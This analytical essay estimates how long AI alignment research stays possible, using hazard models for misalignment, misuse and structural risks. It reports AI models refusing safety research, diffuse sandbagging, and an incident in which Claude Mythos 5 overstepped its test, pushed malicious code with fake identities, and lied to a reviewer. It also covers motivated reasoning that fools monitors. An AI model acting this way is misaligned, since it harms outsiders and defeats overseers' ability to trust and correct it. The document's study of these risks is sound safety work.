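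The proof for Example A doesn't cover hazards with different doubling times, but a looser bound still holds. The total hazard starts at 15 times the misalignment hazard, and because misalignment grows fastest, this ratio never rises above 15. Compared with a misalignment-only model, the median therefore falls by at most log2(15) misalignment doubling times, or 15.6 months. The actual fall is 6.3 months.

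### Which risk is the largest

Integrating each risk's hazard over the whole window gives the chance that the risk causes the first failure: 51.9 percent for misalignment, 29.6 percent for misuse and 18.5 percent for structural disruption.

If misalignment were the only hazard in Example B, it would eventually end every window. Adding the other two hazards lowers its share from 100 to 52 percent without making any AI system safer, because one of them ends the window first in nearly half of the cases.

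The ranking also depends on the date. At the start, misuse is ten times as large as misalignment and makes up two thirds of the total hazard. Misalignment passes structural disruption in month 12 and misuse at about month 16. By month 24, misalignment makes up 64 percent of the total.

The window has a 22.4 percent chance of closing in the first year. Misuse accounts for 12.8 percentage points of that, structural disruption for 6.1 and misalignment for 3.5. Misalignment later ends 62 percent of the windows that survive the first year, but an observer who looked only at first-year failures in many such worlds would conclude that misuse was the main problem and misalignment a minor one.

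So "model the largest risk" is ambiguous advice. Somebody who models the risk that is largest in month 0 will choose misuse and get a median of 38.1 months, which is 78 percent too long. Somebody who models the risk that causes most first failures will choose misalignment and get 27.7 months, which is 30 percent too long. The second choice is better, but it requires knowing how fast each hazard will grow, and estimating that is most of the work of building a three-risk model.

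Reducing the hazard that causes the most failures may gain people little time, because another hazard may end the safe period soon afterward. A hazard's share of failures therefore doesn't show how much effort it deserves.

### Months of research are not equal

A month in which AI does a great deal of alignment research is worth more than a month in which it does a little. The research-weighted window takes this into account by multiplying each month's survival probability by that month's research output before adding the months up:

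research-weighted window = ∫ w · S dt

Here w is research output relative to the first month. Its growth is another invented input. If output doubles every six months, w is 1 at the start, 4 after a year and 16 after two years.

Example B then has a research-weighted window of about 236 months of work at the starting pace if misalignment is the only risk, and about 138 with all three risks. Adding the other two risks therefore shortens the research-weighted window by 42 percent, but shortens the mean length of the window by only 24 percent.

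The most productive months come last. In the misalignment-only model, slightly more than half of the expected research happens after month 24, and the window has a 70 percent chance of lasting that long. With all three risks, the chance falls to 40 percent. Much of the risk from misuse and structural disruption comes early in Example B, but a window that closes in month 10 also loses the research that would have happened in month 30.

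| Research output doubles every | Window with misalignment only | Window with all three risks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (plain months) | 26.6 | 20.2 | 24% |
| 12 months | 69.3 | 46.3 | 33% |
| 6 months | 236 | 138 | 42% |
| 4 months | 1,000 | 519 | 48% |

In the last row, research output grows exactly as fast as the misalignment hazard, and w is always 1,000 times that hazard. The research-weighted window is then 1,000 times the chance that misalignment causes the first failure, which is 1 in the single-risk model and 0.519 in the three-risk model. The proportion of research lost therefore equals the chance that one of the other two risks causes the first failure.

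This is the main way a single-risk model could mislead someone who cares about the research. In Example B, leaving out misuse and structural disruption makes the window look about a third longer than it is and, if output doubles every six months, the amount of research done in it look about 70 percent greater.

One weakness of the weighting is that it counts work in month 30 as equal to the same amount of work spread over the first year, although early findings might be more valuable because later work can build on them. Another is that it assumes AI output keeps doubling. If output stays constant, as in Gan's main scenario, the research-weighted window is the mean. Slower growth would give a reduction of between 24 and 42 percent for Example B.

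### From capability to months

In Examples A and B, the hazards double at fixed time intervals, but the danger presumably depends on what AI can do rather than on the date. A model that accounts for this needs to specify how the hazard changes with capability and when AI will reach each level of capability.

A good deal of evidence supports the second step. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

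It is tempting to use 3.6 months as the doubling time of the hazard as well. That would be right only if the hazard were proportional to task length, so that AI able to do ten-hour tasks was exactly ten times as dangerous per month as AI able to do one-hour tasks. More generally, suppose the hazard is proportional to task length raised to some power b. The hazard's doubling time is then

3.6 months / b

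If b is 1, the hazard doubles every 3.6 months. If the hazard doubles only when AI can do tasks ten times as long, b is 0.30 and the hazard doubles every 12 months. The doubling times in Example B correspond to b values of 0.9 for misalignment, 0.3 for structural disruption and 0.15 for misuse, so each doubling of task length would raise those hazards by 87, 23 and 11 percent respectively. Nobody appears to have measured b for any of the three, so METR's trend cannot confirm or refute Example B.

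There are good reasons to doubt that b is 1. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and taking over a country and running a secret laboratory are both messy. METR also expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

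A 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard. A criminal who can try again after every failure might need a much lower rate, whereas an AI system that would be shut down after one failed escape might need a much higher one. Each hazard also depends on things outside the AI model that could change while task length stayed the same, such as how many people have access to the model, how closely anyone is watching, and how well hospitals and power grids can cope with an attack.

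### Errors in the level and in the trend

Errors in measuring the level of capability have different effects from errors in measuring its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people.

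An error in the level by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months. That matters for a 21-month window, though not enormously. An error in the growth rate has a larger effect as time passes. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the growth rate.

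Naam (2026) thinks the problem is much bigger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares estimates on METR's scale with data on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal task horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor of 33 would amount to five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months at METR's pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict, which would lengthen every doubling time in the conversion.

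It isn't obvious which series is better for modeling the hazards. Breaking into a computer system resembles METR's tasks, because the attacker knows whether the attack has worked. Gaining lasting control over an institution looks more like the work in Naam's data.

Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

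### What faster progress does to the window

If capability starts to grow twice as fast, the effect on the window depends on what kind of hazard there is. Gan shows this by adding up the danger over levels of capability instead of over months. Leaving aside pauses and safety knowledge,

H = ∫ h(F) · t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where t′(F) is the time AI spends per unit of capability at level F. Doubling the speed halves the first part, the state hazard, and leaves the second part, the step hazard, unchanged.

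Doubling the speed of AI progress from the start shortens the median window in Example B. If all three risks are state hazards, they begin at the same monthly rates as before and double every 2, 12 and 6 months, respectively, which shrinks the median window from 21.4 to 13.8 months. If they are all step hazards, the starting rates also double, because AI advances twice as far each month, and the median halves to 10.7 months.

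In the state-hazard case, faster progress makes the window shorter in months but lets AI get further before it closes. By month 13.8, AI has made as much progress as it would have made in 27.7 months at the original speed. This might help alignment research if the main limit is how capable the AI researchers are, but if the limit is human review or experiments that take a fixed amount of time, the research loses more than a third of its months and gains nothing in return.

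The range of plausible speeds is very wide. For the takeoff, Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Model with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. A hazard curve fixed in terms of capability could therefore produce a window of months or of many years, and more careful survival mathematics would not narrow that range.

### A hazard that peaks and then falls

So far the hazards have only stayed constant or risen. On one rival view, the danger from misaligned AI is greatest when systems are mildly to moderately superhuman, and declines after that.

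The argument begins with the claim that AI roughly as smart as humans would have few ways to cause an existential disaster. It would struggle to build an independent power base or secretly set up a leading AI laboratory. Far more capable systems could do both, but by the time they exist, people and earlier AI systems should have learned a lot about how to build minds that think safely, and should know better which technical routes are dangerous.

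The worst period would fall in between, partly because research on making AI more capable has better metrics than research on making it safe, and so may be easier to automate. AI could then speed up capabilities research while safety research still depended on slow human judgment.

A critic could accept the first half of this story but reject the decline, which requires safety research to catch up and AI to become good at questions whose answers are hard to check. Otherwise, greater capability may only increase the danger.

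The hazard's shape matters a great deal in a single-risk model. Suppose the misalignment hazard in Example B rises as before until month 24, when it is 6.4 percent a month, and then halves every four months. Its cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.733. If misalignment is the only danger, the median window lengthens from 27.7 to 36.9 months, and there is a 48 percent chance that the window never closes. The mean is therefore infinite and no longer a useful measure.

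With all three risks, the same change has very little effect. The median stays at 21.4 months because it comes before the peak, and the mean rises from 20.2 to 22.8 months. Misuse and structural disruption are still growing, so they eventually close nearly all the windows that misalignment would have left open.

The window has a real chance of staying open indefinitely only if every hazard falls fast enough for its cumulative total to level off. If all three peaked in month 24 and then declined as fast as they had risen, about 10 percent of windows would never close. However, the argument for a peak is about misaligned AI. Better knowledge of how to build safe AI gives no particular reason to expect fewer people to misuse unsafe AI. Institutions might eventually adapt to AI, or they might keep getting weaker as they hand over more of their work to it.

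## Misuse: the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the spread of capable open models

Example B assumed that the misuse hazard starts at 1 percent a month and doubles every two years. Those numbers were invented, and replacing them with evidence would require knowing what drives the hazard. Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns hacking with open-weight models, whose parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run.

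### Four factors

One way to take the misuse hazard apart is to treat it as a product:

misuse hazard = N · a · p · q

N is the number of people or groups who can get a dangerous enough model, and a is the average number of attempts each makes per month to cause large-scale harm. Each attempt has a chance p of succeeding against current defences, and each success has a chance q of being bad enough to end the window. Suppose 100,000 groups have access, one in a thousand makes an attempt each month, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and one success in a thousand ends the window. The hazard is then 0.1 percent a month.

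Those four inputs are made up, and their errors multiply. If each input might be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 81 at worst, and typically by about 9 if the errors are independent.

N depends mostly on availability. Capability has more effect on p, although p also depends on the defenders and could fall while AI improves. The number of attempts depends on both availability and capability, because people try more often when an attempt takes few resources and is likely to work. Capability also raises q, but q depends on what attackers want as well. For example, a gang that locks a hospital's files needs a working economy to collect a ransom.

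Multiplying averages can therefore mislead. Government hacking units probably have the best chance of success, but few governments want to wreck a world economy they depend on. A proper calculation would multiply the factors separately for each type of attacker and add the results.

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights permanently gives up those options. N can jump on the day of the release, and nobody can recall the copies. In Gan's terms, this is a state hazard.

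Open models can also make attempts cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got equally far for an estimated $46. DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost $1.19 but didn't get as far.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more of this training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both for the public version and kept the ordinary coding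 tasks.

Moonshot then compared the public version with one trained without the removal. The test asks a model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with up to three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, public version | 81.0% |
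| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal undid about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the public model is still more than twice as good as K3 at this test.

How much the removal reduces p depends on how many successes of this kind an attack needs and whether the attacker can retry. If an attack needs one success, p falls by about a tenth. If it needs ten in a row, each with these odds and no retries, the public version completes 12 percent of attacks and the other version 37 percent, so p falls by two thirds. The reduction would be much smaller for an attacker who can keep retrying.

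Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that push the absolute limit of hacking ability, according to the Reuters report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It also argued that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that it rests on an in-house test that outsiders can't check, and that 81 percent is a high score for a model anyone can download.

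If Moonshot's test is a fair guide, attackers could already get a slightly better open model for this purpose from DeepSeek, so K3.1 Pro added little to the misuse hazard. The version without the removal would have given everyone a more capable model for this purpose than they already had. One developer's restraint helps only if its model would otherwise have been the most dangerous one available, and only until another developer publishes a more capable one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai made a different choice a few months earlier, deliberately training GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities and then delaying publication of the weights by two weeks to work on safety controls.

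### How far open models lag

The most capable models are closed, and open ones reach the same level some months later. The misuse hazard from attackers who can't get past a closed model's safeguards therefore depends on how capable the best open model is.

Several analyses have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time from the first day a public closed model had a given score to the day an open model with an equal score had its weights released. At the research group Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) measure the lag in general ability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and Lee and Barry (2026) measure the lag in hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that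 models can complete.

| Measurement | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | General | 64 days |
| Edwards and Emberson, best open models from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Task length | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Open models seem to lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. The lag may be shrinking, since AISI's newer estimate is 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But Lee and Barry's later result is at the upper end of that range, and the two groups use different tests, so it isn't clear that the lag is still shrinking.

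Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with private data.

The lag also grows between releases. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, 29 days later, because no open model had overtaken it. If a new leading open model arrived every four months, each two months behind at release, the lag would range from two to six months and average four. Raschka adds that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

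In Example B, where the misuse hazard doubles every 24 months, shortening the lag by three months raises that hazard by only 9 percent at any given date and reduces the median window from 21.4 to 21.0 months. If the hazard doubled every four months, the same change would raise it by 68 percent. How much the lag matters therefore depends on the hazard's growth rate, which nobody has measured.

Closed models don't keep attackers out entirely either. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, cites Anthropic's autumn 2025 report of an espionage campaign that AI carried out almost entirely, and reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous hacking tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026.

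### What the models can do in an attack

AISI tests models on a set of 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. The short tasks range from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require skills an expert takes more than ten years to learn, and the model gets five attempts at each. The main simulated network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

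AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the network test on Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Succeeding against a well-protected company would be harder, because the simulation has no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that was built in deliberately.

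GLM-5.3 came next. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it can build complete attacks on its own, an ability Anthropic had announced in Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. Simple techniques got around its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The authors work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the finding about safeguards fits AISI's experience with other open models.

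In a controlled test, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Publishing a fix therefore briefly increases the danger, because it reveals the flaw before users receive the fix.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says of that experiment that a working attack is only one step towards harm. The attacker also has to reach victims and do something damaging with the access. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks AI could change criminal hacking because it helps with many of these steps at once. A few people could supervise teams of hacking agents on their own machines, which would increase the number of attempts even if each one were no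 more likely to succeed.

None of these tests measures biological ability, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. A biological attack is perhaps the most plausible way for misuse to end the safe period, because a pathogen can spread without further help from the attacker and can't be stopped with a software update. But such an attack also needs materials, equipment and laboratory work, which a downloaded model doesn't supply. The lag for biology could be longer or shorter than the lag for hacking, and some relevant abilities may come with general scientific skill, much as Moonshot's model gained hacking ability along with coding ability.

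Experiments on biological misuse usually measure uplift, by comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model, so even a good one would not give a monthly hazard. Suppose a trial found that AI doubled the share of novices who could complete a laboratory procedure. That ratio would help estimate p, but turning it into a hazard would also require knowing the number of people trying, their chance of success without AI, and how often a success would lead to a disaster that stopped the research.

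### AI on the defenders' side

The same abilities can lower p. Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, which is stronger than finding them one at a time, but only for the code and properties it covers.

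So the lag also gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose defenders with the newest closed model find and repair half of the remaining flaws every three months (another invented figure). When attackers get an equally good open model, a quarter of the flaws are left if the lag was six months, and half if it was three. The shorter lag barely changed the median in Example B, but here it doubles the number of flaws that attackers can use.

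Finding flaws is also easier than fixing them, because somebody has to write and install each fix, and many organisations are slow. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of the AI platform Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions more. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, replies in the same article that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

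Others think it is already too late to restrict access. A commentary in Lawfare says that governments should prepare for everyone having a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and put less effort into restricting models and more into securing systems. Securing systems is a sensible defense against hacking, whatever one thinks about restrictions, because it also works against attackers who already have the weights. But this approach gives less reason to publish a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, because new vaccines and better disease surveillance take longer to develop than software fixes.

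If better attacks alone would double p every 12 months and better defences alone would halve it every 24 months, p doubles every 24 months, since 1/12 − 1/24 = 1/24. If defences halved it every 12 months instead, p would stay constant. The misuse hazard can therefore rise slowly, or even fall, while hacking scores rise rapidly.

### Why there is no monthly rate

Open models are getting much better at hacking, and the best of them match the hacking ability of the best closed models roughly four to seven months later. Access is also hard to reverse once weights are public. This makes p likely to rise wherever defences don't keep up. But benchmarks don't measure a, which depends on people's intentions, or q, which depends on how far damage would spread, so they can't by themselves give the chance per month that misuse ends the window.

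Another approach is to count the months in which nothing terrible has happened. With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of getting through T months is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that a quiet period leaves plausible by the usual statistical standard:

λ = 3 / T

By early December 2026, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for roughly three months without a catastrophe. That record is compatible with a rate of up to 1.0 catastrophes a month, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe every month. Hardly anyone believes the rate is that high, but the record alone can't rule it out. Three months is also too short to tell lower rates apart, since a period that long without a catastrophe is 97 percent likely at a rate of 1 percent a month and 99.7 percent likely at 0.1 percent. Ruling out 1 percent a month this way would take 25 years without a catastrophe.

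Starting the count earlier helps less if the rate of catastrophe has been rising. Four years without a catastrophe would put an upper limit of about 6 percent a month on a constant rate. But if the rate has doubled every six months, most of those years were much safer than the present, and all four together carry only as much risk as 8.6 months at today's rate. The upper limit on today's rate is then 35 percent a month.

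More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. Within weeks, "Black October" brought a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and more reported hacks. Lambert largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and doubted whether "fine" was the right word. The October events did not stop alignment research, so they don't count as ending the safe period, but they make it harder to treat the quiet month before them as typical.

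Misuse rates for weaker models don't carry over to stronger ones, because an attack can fail at any step and small improvements at every step add up. In the simulated network, the most capable American models got 1.7 times as far as Kimi K3 on average, but the two best finished six and seven of their ten attempts, while K3 finished one. An August estimate of the misuse hazard based on what people had done with K3 would have reflected a model that solved a third of Moonshot's hacking tasks, but by November anyone could download one that solved four fifths.

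## Misalignment: the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test and the 2026 risk reports

Misalignment needs no human attacker, so its hazard has different factors from the misuse hazard:

misalignment hazard = m · o · v

Here m is the chance that the model in use has aims that would lead it to attempt something disastrous, o is the number of good opportunities it gets each month, and v is the chance that an attempt succeeds and ends the window. With made-up values of 1 percent for m, ten for o and 1 percent for v, the hazard is 0.1 percent a month, which is the starting misalignment hazard in Example B.

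### Aims, opportunities and success

Unlike human attackers, all copies of a model have the same weights and so probably much the same aims. This makes m closer to a single risk taken with each new model than to an independent risk each month. Suppose a new model has a 5 percent chance of having harmful aims, and a model with such aims would cause a disaster at a rate of 20 percent a month. The hazard starts at 1 percent a month and then falls, because each month without a disaster makes it more likely that the model is harmless. The chance of disaster within a year is therefore 4.5 percent, compared with 11 percent if the hazard stayed constant. The total chance can't exceed 5 percent until the developer trains another model, which may also have harmful aims.

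That is one reason to treat much of the misalignment danger as a step hazard. But months without incident are not reassuring if a model with bad aims would wait until it was likely to win, because a harmless model's record would look the same.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a chain of claims about similar factors. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that it is very unlikely to have overlooked severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It is less sure about its safeguards, and thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have that kind of misalignment. Its worst-case argument therefore depends heavily on m being tiny and on the models having little ability to act covertly.

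### Research that only looks useful

An AI with bad aims could end the window without seizing power if developers had handed it most of the alignment research and it did that research slightly badly. It might choose a test that was unlikely to reveal a fault, or leave a bug in an important experiment. Results would keep appearing, so everyone would think the window was still open, but the research would be worthless. Anthropic discusses a danger of this type as "diffuse sandbagging" (sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability).

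Sabotage may take much less capability than a takeover, because the main obstacle is the people who check the work. Suppose the AI sabotages one result in a hundred, and a reviewer who looks at a sabotaged result notices the problem one time in five. The chance that nobody has noticed anything is 82 percent after reviewing 100 randomly chosen results and 14 percent after 1,000. A saboteur could also pick the results that matter most, such as those that developers use to decide whether the next model is safe.

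Sabotage can cause a large loss even if people eventually discover it. If research output doubles every six months, 80 percent of the first two years' output comes in the second year. Sabotage that began in month 12 and was discovered in month 24 could ruin all of the second year's output, although the window would nominally have lasted two years.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with the research. Refusals also slow the work, but people can see them. In later tests, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 started sabotaging safety research unprompted, and that both refused much less often. However, Mythos Preview continued sabotage already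 under way at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, and AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

An AI could also produce bad research without having bad aims. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an AI trained on human approval could mislead its reviewers unintentionally.

### What Mythos 5 did in July

A test in July 2026 gave much more direct evidence of a model acting against its developers' wishes. AISI had seven models attack simulated computer networks, 122 times in all, to find a protected piece of data. It left internet access on, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking in the versions customers get.

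According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it failed to solve the task by permitted means and looked for a way in through public software. It submitted malicious code to an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake identities to press for the code's approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an honest mistake, pretended to fix them, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

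AISI thinks the model did all this to finish its task. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but the model also broke the rules in runs where it had what it needed. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. So "harmful aims" in the definition of m has to include ordinary aims that a model pursues without enough regard for others.

AISI created the opportunity by leaving the internet connected without monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network. The team stopped everything within about an hour. The attacks failed mostly because people were careful, and AISI says several nearly succeeded.

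Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic rates the worst case about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software index during another test.

### The replays

During the original run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would look more like a misunderstanding. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They condensed the earlier work into a summary, added facts to it, and let the model continue in a simulation with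 no internet connection.

The added facts suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. When the summary included 16 of these facts, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 replays. Adding a further section with instructions not to attack reduced this to 3 out of 25.

When asked directly, though, with about four of the added facts in the summary, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it said that the maintainer was fictional, it often gave bad reasons. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers' projects do. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi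 and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favours it because it helps models complete tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

Motivated reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may find a plausible account of why everything is fine. Anthropic thinks its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed one of its earlier incidents for this reason.

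The researchers then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the drop among its newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think the evidence is enough to tell whether it did. The newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. If they behaved well because they suspected a test, the rate outside tests might not have fallen. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because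 the model stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have zeros in the table, but for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles. OpenAI's two later models attempted deliveries in 7 and 32 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think greater capability may explain part of that increase.

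### What an incident says about a rate

A single event gives only an imprecise estimate of a rate, even under ideal conditions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average number of events in the same period runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a 220-fold range.

It is also hard to choose the denominator for a rate of misconduct. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of its runs in the July test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers other cases, describes an automated search of about 481 million records of its models' activity. The search found four serious incidents, or roughly one per 120 million records, and Anthropic already knew about all four. The two figures are compatible because the July runs gave the model internet access, a hard hacking task and no filters, while most of the 481 million records probably gave the models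 no chance to attack anyone outside. The July figure is closer to m for this one kind of misconduct, and the figure from the search mixes m with o.

Neither figure is a monthly rate, and neither includes the chance that an attempt would succeed and end the window. The July runs also weren't independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

The incident does show that a model can deceive and attack strangers without anyone telling it to. Setting the misalignment hazard m to zero for current systems is therefore hard to defend, at least if m includes harm done in pursuit of an assigned task. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. No misalignment failure has yet ended the window, but a short period without one is weak evidence of a low hazard, for the same reason as with misuse.

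### METR's review and its expiry date

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assess Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers, who work at METR, agree with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

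The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

If they are right, the product m · o · v was small mainly because v was small, and v rises as AI improves. Suppose v doubles every four months, like the misalignment hazard in Example B, while m and o stay the same. The hazard is then eight times as high after a year. Developers are also likely to give better models more access and more work. If that made o double every 12 months, the hazard would double every three months, since 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and would be 16 times as high after a year. Better alignment and safeguards would then have to reduce the hazard 16-fold every year to keep it constant.

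That isn't impossible. The newer Claude models may really be better behaved, and AI can help to monitor AI. But a judgement that rests on limited capability goes out of date as capability grows, and METR's trend implies that the length of task AI can complete grew about two and a half times between mid-July and early December. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment with much greater access, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

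### A shelved model and a table of cheats

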